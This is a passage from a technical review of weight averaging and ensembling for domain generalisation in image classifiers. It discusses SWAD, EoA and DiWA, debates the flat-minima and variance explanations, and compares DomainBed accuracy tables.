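| SMA | 87.5 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 50.3 | 46.0 | 66.5 |
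| ERM (Cha and colleagues) | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |

SWAD is 0.4 points ahead on average, but its ERM baseline is also 0.2 points higher, so it gains 2.7 points over ERM and the other method gains 2.5. Cha and colleagues advertise a gain of 3.6 points because they compare SWAD with an older ERM score of 63.3%. Much of the difference between that score and their own ERM baseline comes from DomainNet, where they trained three times as long as the older work did.

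The choice of baseline matters just as much for larger networks. On a RegNetY-16GF with 81 million parameters, pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images, SMA improved on its ERM baseline by 5.0 points, from 70.6% to 75.6%. SWAD improved on its own ERM baseline by 5.2 points, from 68.0% to 73.2%.

SWAD adds more computation to training than SMA because it has to measure validation loss two to six times as often as DomainBed normally does. Less frequent checks could miss the start or end of its window. SMA needs no extra checks, which makes it the simpler choice for a network that starts from pre-trained weights.

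The gain from averaging also depends on how well the original model was trained. *High-Rate Mixout* starts from a stronger ERM baseline on OfficeHome than Arpit and colleagues did. A moving average raises its ResNet-50 from 70.5% to 71.6%, a gain of 1.1 points, while they found a gain of 4.0 points on the same dataset. Mixout randomly swaps most of the weights for their pre-trained values at each training step. Adding a moving average to Mixout improved the ResNet-50 by 0.5 points but lowered the accuracy of a small vision transformer from 72.6% to 72.4%, so the benefits of the two methods seem to overlap.

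Averaging can also improve accuracy when there is no domain shift. When Arpit and colleagues pooled all the domains of a dataset and tested on held-out images from the same pool, SMA raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.8% on PACS and from 77.1% to 83.6% on OfficeHome.

### The flat-minima explanation

Cha and colleagues explain SWAD's success by the shape of the loss. A *flat* minimum is a set of weights around which the loss stays low, and at a *sharp* minimum small changes to the weights raise it steeply. For example, with a single weight θ, the losses θ² and 100θ² are both zero at θ = 0, but moving the weight by 0.1 raises the first to 0.01 and the second to 1.

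Averaging should help if a new domain shifts the loss surface, because weights at the bottom of a narrow valley may then lie on its wall, while weights in the middle of a wide valley still have a low loss. Ordinary training tends to stop near the edge of a wide valley, but the weights move around the valley during training, so their average lies nearer the centre. Cha and colleagues plotted the loss on a plane through three checkpoints of a PACS run, and the average of the three lay near the centre of the low-loss region for both the training domains and the hidden one.

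They also derived a bound on the loss in a new domain. Let Ê(θ) be the average training loss, and define the robust loss as the highest training loss within distance γ of the current weights:

Ê^γ(θ) = max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ γ of Ê(θ + Δ).

For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss E_T(θ) in the new domain T satisfies, with high probability,

E_T(θ) < Ê^γ(θ) + (1/2I) Σᵢ Div(Dᵢ, T) + C.

Here, I is the number of training domains Dᵢ. Div is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two domains assign to any one set of inputs. C accounts for the finite number of training pictures. Flat minima have a low robust loss, so finding one lowers the first term.

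This bound gives little support in practice, because the other two terms can be too large. A set such as "bare pencil lines on white paper" contains nearly all sketches and almost no photographs, which puts Div close to its maximum of 2 and the middle term close to 1. The bound then shows only that a loss which cannot exceed 1 is below roughly 1 plus the remaining terms. C can be even larger, because it includes the logarithm of the number of balls of size γ needed to cover the space of possible weights, and that logarithm grows with the number of weights. For 23 million weights, 10,000 pictures and a space only ten times as wide as γ, this part alone would make C about 73. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that C is a problem for small γ and attribute this to a loose step in the proof. They also assume that the same input has the same label in every domain, which excludes correlation shift.

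The SWAD paper's measurements are better evidence. On PACS, SWAD's solutions were flatter than those of ERM and SWA in every comparison, measured by the average rise in loss when the weights were moved a fixed distance in 100 random directions. Better in-domain learning did not seem to explain SWAD's gain on hidden domains, because CutMix, which trains on pictures pasted together from two others, nearly matched SWAD on in-domain data (97.6% against 97.7%) but scored 83.8% on hidden domains, below ERM.

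### Objections to the flat-minima explanation

Ramé and colleagues object that flatness and domain shift are separate terms in the bound. A flatter minimum lowers the bound by the same amount however far the new domain is from the training data, and it doesn't change the shift term. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect averaging to be especially useful on new domains.

They also compare averaging with *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which is designed to find flat minima. At each step, SAM finds nearby weights with a higher loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. If flatness were what mattered, SAM should do at least as well as averaging. In Cha and colleagues' experiments, SAM's mean accuracy over the five datasets was 64.5%, only 0.3 points above their own ERM runs and 2.4 below SWAD.

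Cha and colleagues found that SWAD reached flatter minima than SAM on PACS, but a difference in flatness may not explain SAM's lower accuracy. On OfficeHome with art hidden, Ramé and colleagues found that SAM's minima were about as flat as those of a moving average, or flatter, on both training and test data, yet SAM was less accurate on art. They used a different measure of flatness from Cha and colleagues, the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss over all the weights.

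The results of combining SAM with weight averaging are harder to reconcile with the flatness account. Ramé and colleagues found that SAM with a moving average was flatter than either method alone but less accurate on the art domain than the moving average alone. Cha and colleagues had already found that adding SAM to SWAD lowered its mean accuracy from 66.9% to 65.5%. Two thirds of that drop came from TerraIncognita, where SAM alone also did worse than ERM. On DomainNet, adding SAM made no difference. The drop is evidence that flatness isn't sufficient for better generalisation, but its size depends heavily on one dataset.

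Later work has not settled the matter. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) compared eight versions of SAM on out-of-domain data. The original beat a plain baseline by 4.76% on average, and the strongest versions beat it by 8.01%. SAM can therefore help under shift, which is compatible with Ramé and colleagues' argument that averaging helps more without finding flatter solutions. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that sharper models had higher error rates on five of six out-of-domain datasets, but this correlation doesn't establish that flatness caused the lower error.

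The flatness explanation could still hold if SAM flattens the wrong loss. Song, Lee and Hwang (2025), in *DGSAM*, show that the pooled loss can be flat where the losses of the separate domains are sharp, and they call such places "fake flat minima". For example, if a small change to the weights raises the loss on cartoons by 0.3 and lowers it on photographs by 0.3, the average loss does not change. Their method reduces sharpness in each domain separately, and they report higher accuracy than earlier domain-generalisation methods. This might explain SAM's weak results, but not why weight averaging does better, since averaging also ignores domains.

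*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) tries to connect flatness to robustness under distribution shift. It proves that a small region around an input corresponds to a region around the weights, so a network that tolerates changes to its weights should also tolerate some changes to its inputs. This argument applies better to slight blur or noise than to a change from photographs to sketches. *SAM-on-the-Curve* (2026) found that networks trained for flatness degraded less under shift than ordinary ones, but cautions that flatness in the weights does not guarantee robustness to changed inputs.

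Other researchers doubt that flatness is a good guide to generalisation. One reason is that flatness is hard to measure, because the same function can have both flat and sharp sets of weights. The network b·a·x computes the same function with a = b = 1 as with a = 100 and b = 0.01, but adding 0.01 to b changes the output by 1% in the first case and doubles it in the second. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes this problem and also cites experiments in which flatter networks generalised worse.

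Doubts about the link between flatness and generalisation remain even after correcting for scale. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) compared many trained networks and found that sharpness was often more closely related to the learning rate than to test error. High learning rates tend to give flatter minima, but during fine-tuning they can also destroy a pre-trained model's useful features and reduce its out-of-domain accuracy. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) found that weight decay, data augmentation and even SAM often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better accuracy, calibration and robustness. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that, for some convex problems, a sharpness-aware method reaches a flat minimum that generalises worse than the solution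 found by ordinary gradient descent, even without a distribution shift.

Sharpness may still be part of the answer. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that sharpness combined with a measure of the network's complexity explained generalisation well in a range of settings, though not all. How well the two explained it depended strongly on how far the researchers moved the weights when measuring sharpness.

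Ramé and colleagues instead attribute the benefit of averaging to lower variance, since the mean of nearby checkpoints makes nearly the same predictions as an ensemble of them. This would also explain why SAM and averaging combine badly. On OfficeHome, checkpoints from a SAM run were less diverse than those from an ordinary run, measured by the ratio of errors that only one of two checkpoints makes to errors that both make, so averaging them had fewer differing errors to cancel. Cha and colleagues had suggested much the same reason for their result with SAM, although they favoured flatness as the general explanation.

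## Ensembles of averaged models

Validation accuracy poorly predicts which of several averaged models will do best on a hidden domain, so an *ensemble of averages* (EoA) uses them all. Arpit and colleagues train six networks, average each one's weights over its own training run, and average the predictions of the six resulting networks.

### The procedure

For each hidden domain, the steps are:

1. Start six runs from the same pre-trained network. Give each its own random seed, hyperparameters and random division of the source pictures into 80% for training and 20% for validation.
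2. Train each network by ERM for 5,000 steps (15,000 on DomainNet), keeping a running mean of its weights from step 100 onwards.
3. Every 300 steps (1,000 on DomainNet), measure the validation accuracy of the averaged network. From each run, keep the averaged weights that score highest.
4. For a new picture, compute the logits of the six kept networks, average them class by class, and choose the class with the largest average.

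The paper's formula also applies the softmax before choosing, but this cannot change the answer because the softmax preserves the order of the logits.

Averaging logits can give a different result from a majority vote, because networks with larger margins have more influence on the average. Suppose four networks each favour "dog" over "horse" by 0.5 logits and two each favour "horse" by 2. A majority vote picks "dog", but the average favours "horse" by a third of a logit.

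The six runs are similar. They all use the same learning rate and batch size, and the only hyperparameters that vary are dropout (0, 0.1 or 0.5) and weight decay (between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴). Two runs also share, on average, 80% of their training pictures. Arpit and colleagues kept the range of hyperparameters narrow because six runs are too few to cover a wide one.

### Accuracy on DomainBed

Arpit and colleagues compared the method with its two ingredients, using three pre-trained networks. The "plain ensemble" below averages the logits of six networks without averaging their weights. The figures are accuracies on hidden domains (%), averaged over the five datasets:

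| Network | Pre-training pictures | ERM | Plain ensemble | SMA | EoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 64.0 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 68.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 1 billion (Instagram), plus ImageNet | 67.7 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 72.7 |
| RegNetY-16GF | 3.6 billion (Instagram) | 70.6 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 76.6 |

EoA is the most accurate method in every row. Its lead over ERM grows with stronger pre-training, from 4.0 points to 5.0 and then 6.0. Weight averaging accounts for this growth, since a single moving average beats ERM by 2.5, 3.9 and 5.0 points. The gain from adding the other five networks shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.1 and then 1.0.

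Ensembling and weight averaging also remove much of the same error. With RegNetY-16GF, ensembling alone gains 4.1 points and weight averaging alone gains 5.0, but together they gain 6.0, less than the 9.1 their separate gains add up to.

The link to pre-training is only tentative, because the three networks also differ in other ways. ResNeXt-50 has about as many parameters as ResNet-50 but a different architecture, and RegNetY-16GF has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet-50.

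With ResNet-50, half of EoA's average lead over the plain ensemble comes from TerraIncognita, where it is 3.1 points ahead. The lead is 1.7 points on OfficeHome, 1.0 on PACS and 0.6 on VLCS. On DomainNet the plain ensemble is slightly better, at 47.7% against 47.4%, because of the Clipart domain, where it scores 68.3% and EoA 65.9%. EoA is marginally ahead on four of the other five domains. With the two more heavily pre-trained networks, EoA leads on DomainNet by 1.8 and 3.1 points.

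The plain ensemble wins ten of the 66 comparisons, which cover 22 hidden domains with three networks each. Its most consistent wins are on LabelMe, one of the photo collections in VLCS, where it leads by 1.3 to 2.0 points with all three networks. Weight averaging itself does badly there. With ResNeXt-50, a single moving average scores 63.3%, compared with 67.8% for ERM.

### Stability during training

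To test whether the combined predictor is also steadier, Arpit and colleagues formed an ensemble from the current versions of the six networks at regular intervals during training. (The method itself may combine networks from different steps.) They compared each ensemble's accuracy on the hidden domain with its members' mean validation accuracy. Averaging the weights raised the Spearman correlation between these accuracies in 19 of the 22 domains and left it at 1 in another. On location L38 of TerraIncognita, the correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.95.

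The correlation fell on TerraIncognita's L43, from 0.59 to 0.38, and on the photographs in PACS, from −0.12 to −0.52. Each correlation comes from about 17 checks of one ensemble, so chance may play a large part. EoA was still more accurate than the plain ensemble, with 61.3% against 60.5% on L43 and 98.0% against 96.5% on photographs. If accuracy hardly changes during a run, the ranking of its checkpoints is mostly noise and has little effect on the result.

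### The number of members and the cost

Arpit and colleagues also varied the number of ResNet-50s in the ensemble. Larger ensembles were usually more accurate, and ensembles of averaged networks beat ensembles of unaveraged ones at every size.

The variance formula for squared error gives a rough idea of how many networks to include. Two networks remove half of the error that an unlimited number of similar networks would remove, and six remove five sixths. A seventh removes only about another 2% of that error. Accuracy need not follow this formula exactly, but six networks probably provide most of the benefit.

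Those six networks take six times as much compute to train and run as one, and six times the storage, though they can train in parallel. The results table compares methods with different compute and storage needs. Its ERM and SMA columns give the mean accuracy of single networks, while each ensemble entry gives the accuracy of one predictor made of six networks. Arpit and colleagues point out this difference.

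The comparison with the mean is right for someone who would otherwise train six networks and keep one with no reliable way to choose, since they can expect roughly the mean accuracy. The plain ensemble is a better baseline for judging what weight averaging adds to an ensemble, because it takes the same compute. EoA beats it by 1.2, 1.6 and 1.9 points for the three networks.

Using a better pre-trained network can help more than building an ensemble. A single ResNeXt-50 with a moving average scores 71.6%, 3.6 points above an ensemble of six averaged ResNet-50s, at a sixth of their combined size.

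The ensemble entries also have no error bars, because Arpit and colleagues built one ensemble per hidden domain from all the available runs. A gap as small as the 0.3 points on DomainNet could be due to chance.

### The variance explanation

Arpit and colleagues attribute both parts of the gain to lower variance. Let f be the prediction of one trained network and f̄ the prediction obtained by averaging the logits of all the networks that the training procedure might produce. The expected cross-entropy (CE) of a single network on the hidden domain is then

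E[CE(y, f)] = E[CE(y, f̄)] + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)].

This is the exact identity for averaged logits, applied to an unlimited ensemble. The first term on the right is the loss of that ensemble, which the paper calls the bias. The second is the average divergence of single networks from the ensemble, which it calls the variance. An unlimited ensemble removes the second term, and a small ensemble removes part of it.

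The identity applies to expected loss, and the paper's own results show that accuracy can behave differently. In three of the 66 comparisons, the plain ensemble was less accurate than its members were on average. With ResNeXt-50 on L38, for example, the members' mean accuracy was 44.7% and the ensemble scored 43.1%. The same happened to EoA in four cases. The largest drop was again with ResNeXt-50 on L38, where the ensemble of six averaged networks scored 46.0% and their mean accuracy was 47.3%. Even in these rare cases, the ensemble's cross-entropy cannot have been higher than the members' average.

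Arpit and colleagues describe the variance term as strictly positive, which is true only if the networks differ. In their theory, the networks differ because each is trained on a fresh sample of data, but the six actual runs draw their training data from the same pool of images, so the samples overlap heavily. The members may therefore agree more than the theory assumes, in which case an ensemble of six would remove less error. The identity also holds for any test data, so it cannot explain why ensembling should help more on a new domain.

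The second part of the explanation is that a moving average imitates an ensemble of all the weights in its run. Write θ̂ for the mean of the weights θ₁ to θ_T. Expanding each network's logit for class k around θ̂ gives

(1/T) Σ f(θₜ)_k ≈ f(θ̂)_k + (1/2T) Σ (θₜ − θ̂)ᵀ H_k (θₜ − θ̂),

where H_k contains the second derivatives of the logit with respect to the weights. The first-order terms cancel because deviations from a mean add up to zero. If the remaining sum is small, averaging the weights gives nearly the same logits as averaging the predictions.

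The toy network b·a·x shows when averaging weights approximates averaging predictions. With weights a = b = 1.1 in one copy and a = b = 0.9 in another, the average prediction is 1.01x and the network with averaged weights returns x, an error of about 1%. With a = b = 1 and a = b = −1, the average prediction is x, but the network with averaged weights returns 0. Weights from a single run are usually more like the first pair.

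Arpit and colleagues tested the approximation on one TerraIncognita run with L46 hidden, using 16 checkpoints and 1,000 pictures from the hidden location. For each of the ten classes, the second-order terms were concentrated near zero, while the logits were spread over a much wider range. This supports the approximation, but small second-order terms could still change a picture's predicted class, because that depends on the gap between the two largest logits, which can be far smaller than the logits themselves.

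By this account, a moving average over 5,000 steps approximates an ensemble of about 4,900 networks. If those networks were as varied as independently trained ones, the average should easily beat an ensemble of six, but with ResNet-50 it scores 66.5% and the ensemble scores 66.8%. Arpit and colleagues infer from these accuracies that networks from one run make similar predictions, so combining independent runs can still help. They do not measure how much the members' predictions differ.

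Lower variance may not be the whole explanation. With the two more heavily pre-trained networks, a single moving average beats the plain ensemble by 0.5 and 0.9 points, which is surprising if it only imitates an ensemble of very similar members. The paper mentions that averaging may also act like Tikhonov regularisation, a penalty on large weights, but says this idea needs more study. Such an effect would change the bias as well as the variance.

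### Results since the original paper

In *QT-DoG*, Javed, Le and Salzmann (2024) made such ensembles much smaller by rounding each network's weights to one of 128 levels, so that a weight takes 7 bits instead of 32. They trained each network normally for 2,000 steps, then switched the rounding on and continued training, so the network had to work well despite the rounding. Rounding only after training lowered accuracy on PACS from 84.7% to 83.7%, while rounding during training raised it to 87.8%.

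Five of these networks, combined by the same logit-averaging rule, scored 68.4% over the five datasets with ResNet-50, against 68.0% for EoA. They need 1.1 times the storage of one ordinary network, while EoA needs six times. The 0.4-point lead is uncertain because neither figure has an error bar and Javed and colleagues took EoA's score from the original paper.

The ensemble adds almost no memory overhead but does add computation, although the paper's abstract says it adds neither. One ResNet-50 took 34 milliseconds per prediction on the processor they used at full precision, and 21 milliseconds with 8-bit weights. Running five 8-bit networks one after another would take about 105 milliseconds, about three times as long as one full-precision network.

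A stronger baseline reduces the benefit of ensembling. In *High-Rate Mixout*, ordinary ResNet-50 training averages 67.8%, almost matching the ensemble of six averaged networks in the original paper. An ensemble of 18 unaveraged networks reaches 68.8%, a gain of 1.0 point, compared with the 2.8 points Arpit and colleagues gained with six. On a small vision transformer, 18 networks gain 1.6 points. The experiments do not include a full EoA, but on OfficeHome one network with a moving average scored 71.6% and the 18-network ensemble scored 71.8%.

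The paper's own method, Mixout, trains a single network and averages 69.1%. This is higher than the ensemble's average only because of TerraIncognita, where Mixout scores 58.4% and the ensemble 54.1%. Over the other four datasets, the ensemble is ahead by 0.7 points. A practitioner might still prefer Mixout because it needs only one network and less computation than ordinary training.

Evaluations of newer methods do not always include ensembles. Nguyen and colleagues include neither deep ensembles nor EoA in their main comparison, which covers every dataset but VLCS. Their mixture-of-experts network averages 66.2%, 4.3 points above ERM on the same transformer. On the same four datasets, EoA with ResNet-50 averages 65.2%, 4.5 points above its own ERM baseline. The two sets of experiments use different pre-trained networks, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that ensembles of ordinary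 averaged networks are still competitive.

Each training step of the new method takes about 12 times as long as a step of ordinary ResNet-50 training, which is more than the six runs of an EoA combined. But its predictions take only about twice as long as a ResNet-50's, while an EoA's take six times as long.

Other researchers use ensembles only during training. *DomED*, a 2026 method, trains several teacher networks on different subsets of the source domains, then trains one student to reproduce their predictions on domains those teachers have not seen. According to its abstract, its accuracy is competitive and the main improvement is better uncertainty estimates.

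### What pre-training already covers

Many recent methods start from CLIP, a pair of networks that turn pictures and captions into vectors. Training brings each picture's vector close to that of its caption. CLIP can classify a picture with no further training by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification. CLIP is trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web, which may already include the kind of pictures found in a benchmark's hidden domain.

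In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) measured how common *renditions*, such as sketches, paintings and clip art, are in training data. They trained classifiers to recognise renditions and ran them on 200 million web pictures used to train CLIP models. At least 7.9% of the pictures, about 16 million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet, or about 5,000 pictures. When they trained CLIP on natural pictures only, it was noticeably worse at recognising renditions.

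Deleting copies of the test pictures from the training data does not solve the problem. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers removed near-duplicates of pictures in several test sets, and CLIP still did well on those sets. But at least 6.4% of the remaining training pictures were renditions, so the model had still seen the style. If pre-training counts as training, sketches are not a hidden domain for such a model.

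This could also affect the larger networks in the EoA experiments, since Instagram pictures probably include drawings and paintings, but Arpit and colleagues did not check whether it does. Familiar styles are unlikely to explain all of the improvement, though. Moving from ResNet-50 to RegNetY-16GF improves EoA by 8.8 points on TerraIncognita, whose camera-trap pictures can't be common on Instagram, and by 8.6 points on average over the five datasets.

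Teterwak and colleagues, who sorted test pictures by how well a pre-trained CLIP model matched them to their labels, measured the match by the cosine similarity between the model's vectors for the two. They called a picture well matched if this was above 0.21 and poorly matched if it was below. They discarded pictures under 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often contained the label as written text. They then fine-tuned the model by several methods, among them the moving average of Arpit and colleagues, though without ensembling. The table gives accuracy averaged over the five datasets (%):

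| Method | All pictures | Well matched | Poorly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 71.5 | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| ERM | 65.5 | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| Moving average | 73.6 | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO with moving average | 77.7 | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| Trained on the hidden domain too | 86.8 | 91.0 | 75.8 |

MIRO is a training method that keeps a network's internal features close to those of the pre-trained model.

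The moving average improved on ERM by 8.7 points on well-matched pictures and 6.0 on poorly matched ones, so its benefit is not limited to what the model had learned before fine-tuning. But ERM is a weak baseline here, because ordinary fine-tuning left the model 6.0 points worse than zero-shot CLIP. On well-matched pictures, the moving average did little more than recover this loss, ending 0.8 points above zero-shot CLIP. That lead depends on TerraIncognita, since the moving average was about three points worse than zero-shot CLIP on the other four datasets.

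Training helped more on the poorly matched pictures, where the moving average beat zero-shot CLIP by 4.9 points. TerraIncognita again contributed most of the gain, rising from 4.5% to 22.2%, while the average gain over the other four datasets was 1.7 points. A model that was also trained on the hidden domain reached 75.8%, so much more improvement was possible.

Averaging may thus help large pre-trained networks partly by limiting how much they forget. That would fit the earlier finding that the gain from weight averaging grew with stronger pre-training, while the further gain from ensembling did not. This remains a conjecture for the Instagram-trained networks, because Arpit and colleagues did not measure how well those networks perform without fine-tuning.

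A model may misclassify a picture even if it saw a similar one in pre-training. Teterwak and colleagues also looked up each test picture's nearest neighbour in the pre-training data. Closeness to this neighbour predicted accuracy after fine-tuning only weakly, and the match between the picture and its label predicted it much better. This is compatible with the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, because a model may need to see sketches to learn them well and still learn some of them badly.

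TerraIncognita is the dataset that pre-training covers worst, and results on it vary widely. *Simulate, Refocus and Ensemble* (2025) lists 33.9% for zero-shot CLIP, 46.6% to 51.7% for five earlier CLIP-based methods and 60.8% for its own. EoA with RegNetY-16GF had already reached 61.1%. Yet Javed and colleagues report 60.9% for CLIP with plain ERM, while Teterwak and colleagues report 39.0% for ERM on a CLIP model of the same architecture, though perhaps with different pre-trained weights. Teterwak and colleagues' moving average raises this to 50.7%, still ten points below Javed and colleagues' baseline. Averaging could therefore help a well-tuned CLIP model much less than Teterwak and colleagues' table suggests, and neither group tests an ensemble of averaged CLIP networks.

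## Averaging weights compared with averaging predictions

An ensemble of six averaged networks has to run all six on every new picture. Averaging the six networks' weights together would leave only one network to run. It can replace the ensemble only if it predicts about equally well, which depends mainly on how far apart the six sets of weights are.

### How the difference grows with distance

Arpit and colleagues' Taylor expansion for the checkpoints of one run works for any members whose weights are close together. The first-order terms cancel, and if Δ is the largest distance of any member from the mean of the weights, what remains is

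ensemble − averaged network = O(Δ²).

Ramé and colleagues apply this result to networks from separate runs.

At short distances, halving Δ divides the difference between the two methods by about four. The members' own predictions come together more slowly, in proportion to Δ. The toy network b·a·x shows both rates. Let one member have a = b = 1 + δ and the other a = b = 1 − δ, so that the averaged network has a = b = 1. For x = 1, the predictions are:

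| δ | Members | Ensemble | Averaged network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.21 and 0.81 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.44 and 0.64 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 and 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4 and 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling δ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the members' disagreement, from 0.4 to 0.8, and quadruples the difference in the last column. Members can therefore disagree quite a lot while the averaged network's prediction stays close to the ensemble's.

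This doesn't prove that the averaged network keeps the ensemble's gain in accuracy. For squared error, that gain is the spread of the members' predictions, which shrinks at the same rate as the discrepancy, in proportion to Δ², as the members move closer together. At δ = 0.1 the spread is 0.04. If the right answer is 2, the ensemble's squared error is 0.98 and the averaged network's is 1.00, so weight averaging loses half of the gain. If the right answer is 0, the errors are 1.02 and 1.00 respectively, so weight averaging does better. Only experiments can settle which method is more accurate.

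Ramé and colleagues compared averaging weights with averaging predictions on sets of two to nine ResNet-50s, with OfficeHome's art domain held out from training. Averaging weights was slightly but consistently more accurate. They found the same on PACS and left the explanation to future work.

*High-Rate Mixout* reports a similar result for a different kind of ensemble. Each of Mixout's random swaps of weights creates a different sub-network. After training, one can average the predictions of many random sub-networks or run a single network with suitably scaled weights. An ensemble of about 50 sub-networks matched the single network on the training domains, but on the hidden art domain of OfficeHome, an ensemble of 100 was still about one point behind. Pairs of sub-networks also disagreed more there, choosing different classes for 43% of the art pictures, compared with 28% of pictures from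 the training domains. The paper's tentative explanation is that unfamiliar pictures depend on features that many sub-networks lack.

### Close in weights, different in predictions

Ramé and colleagues add a distance term, which they call *locality*, to the formula for an ensemble's expected squared error. The term is O(Δ̄²), where Δ̄² is the expected value of Δ² over repetitions of the training procedure. Training the members in more varied ways makes their errors less alike, which lowers the covariance, but it also tends to move their weights apart, which raises the locality term. An ensemble that averages predictions has no locality term and can benefit from any source of variety.

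In practice, Ramé and colleagues accept a weaker condition than closeness, called *linear mode connectivity*: the loss must stay low along the straight line between two networks. The usual measure is the loss barrier,

B = max over 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1 of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)],

where L is the loss and λ is the position on the line. Two networks are linearly connected if B is close to zero. The toy networks with a = b = 1 and a = b = −1 are not. At position λ the network between them computes (1 − 2λ)²x, which is zero for every input at the midpoint.

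A shared starting point makes connectivity much more likely. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025) describes experiments in which Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders. Copies trained from scratch ended up in different low-loss regions, or *basins*, except in the case of one small network for handwritten digits. Copies that started from the same pre-trained weights stayed connected.

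### From model soups to DiWA

In 2022 Wortsman and colleagues used this property to improve on the usual hyperparameter search, in which a practitioner fine-tunes a pre-trained network many times with different settings and keeps only the best result. They averaged the weights of several of these networks and called the result a *model soup*. Their *greedy* version adds one network at a time and keeps it only if validation accuracy improves. According to *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026), such soups could beat the best single network without extra computation per prediction, but the strongest ones were built from a large pool of networks.

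Ramé and colleagues developed a similar method for domain generalisation in the same year, *Diverse Weight Averaging* (DiWA). It works as follows:

1. Take a pre-trained network and attach a new classifier layer. Every run starts from the same weights, including those of the classifier.
2. Fine-tune the network in separate runs, normally 20, with different hyperparameters and data orders. From each run, keep the weights with the highest validation accuracy.
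3. Average all the kept weights (*uniform* selection), or rank the networks by validation accuracy and add each one only if it doesn't lower the validation accuracy of the average (*restricted* selection).

The hyperparameters come from what Ramé and colleagues call a mild range. The learning rate is 1, 3 or 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the batch size is always 32. DomainBed's standard range, which they call extreme, allows learning rates up to about six times the mild maximum, batch sizes from 8 to about 45 and much stronger weight decay.

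They tested both conditions, the shared start and the mild range, on OfficeHome with art hidden. The table gives accuracy on art (%):

| Classifier's starting weights | Hyperparameters | DiWA of 20 | Ensemble of 20 | DiWA of 60 | Ensemble of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Mild | 67.3 | 66.1 | 67.7 | 66.5 |
| Different | Mild | 65.0 | 67.5 | 65.9 | 68.5 |
| Shared | Extreme | 56.6 | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.7 |

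With 20 networks, giving each run its own classifier initialisation lowered DiWA's accuracy by 2.3 points and raised the ensemble's by 1.4 points. Extreme hyperparameters hurt both methods because they produced some poor individual networks, but they hurt DiWA far more. In a separate test on pairs of networks, a larger gap between their learning rates made the predictions more diverse and made weight averaging fall further behind the ensemble.

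The most accurate predictor in the table is an ensemble of 60 networks with different classifier initialisations. Comparisons in which every network has the same initialisation therefore favour weight averaging, because only ensembles can use the variety that different initialisations add. The main DomainBed comparison between DiWA and ensembles of 20 networks is one of these.

DiWA still averages more varied networks than a moving average does. Ramé and colleagues found a higher ratio of unshared to shared errors between networks from separate runs than between checkpoints from the same run. They then took 60 networks from separate runs and 60 checkpoints from one good run, ranked each group by validation accuracy, and averaged the weights of the top M in each. With few networks, the two averages were equally accurate on the art domain, but as M grew, the average over separate runs became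 the more accurate one.

The training objective can also vary. Some runs used CORAL and others used a method that blends images from different domains. Averaging their weights with those of ordinary ERM runs raised accuracy on art from 67.3% to 68.4%. Networks trained with somewhat different objectives can therefore remain connected if they share a starting point.

### Why the kind of shift matters

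Ramé and colleagues' claim that correlation shift raises the bias and diversity shift the variance has two halves, which rest on different assumptions.

For the bias, assume squared error and labels without noise. Let f_S(x) and f_T(x) be the correct outputs in the source and target domains, and let f̄(x) be the average prediction over many training runs. If f̄ is almost exactly right on source inputs, the expected squared bias in the target domain is approximately

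∫_shared (f_T − f_S)² p_T dx + ∫_new (f_T − f̄)² p_T dx.

The first integral covers inputs that occur in both domains and measures correlation shift. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the target domain reverses all of them. Then f_T − f_S is 1 or −1 everywhere, and the squared bias is 1 no matter how many networks are combined. The second integral covers inputs that never occur in the source domains, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs. Averaging cannot reduce this part either. Ramé and colleagues suggest that pre-training can help by giving the two domains more features in common.

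For the variance, they assume the *kernel regime*, which describes very wide networks. In this regime a network behaves like a simpler model whose predictions depend on a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, K(x, x′). Suppose also that every training picture xᵢ has the same similarity λ_S to itself and almost none to the others. The variance of the prediction for a new picture x is then

var(x) = K(x, x) − (1/λ_S) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)².

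If K(x, x) and λ_S are both 1, a picture with a similarity of 0.9 to one training picture and 0 to the rest has a variance of 0.19. If the 0.9 is instead 0.2, the variance is 0.96. The average variance over a domain increases with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between the training and test inputs.

The experiments are far from meeting these assumptions. The ResNet-50s in DomainBed have finite width and are trained with cross-entropy, and some of their training images are similar, such as photographs of different dogs. Ramé and colleagues sketch a version of the argument that allows groups of similar training images, but do not fully prove it.

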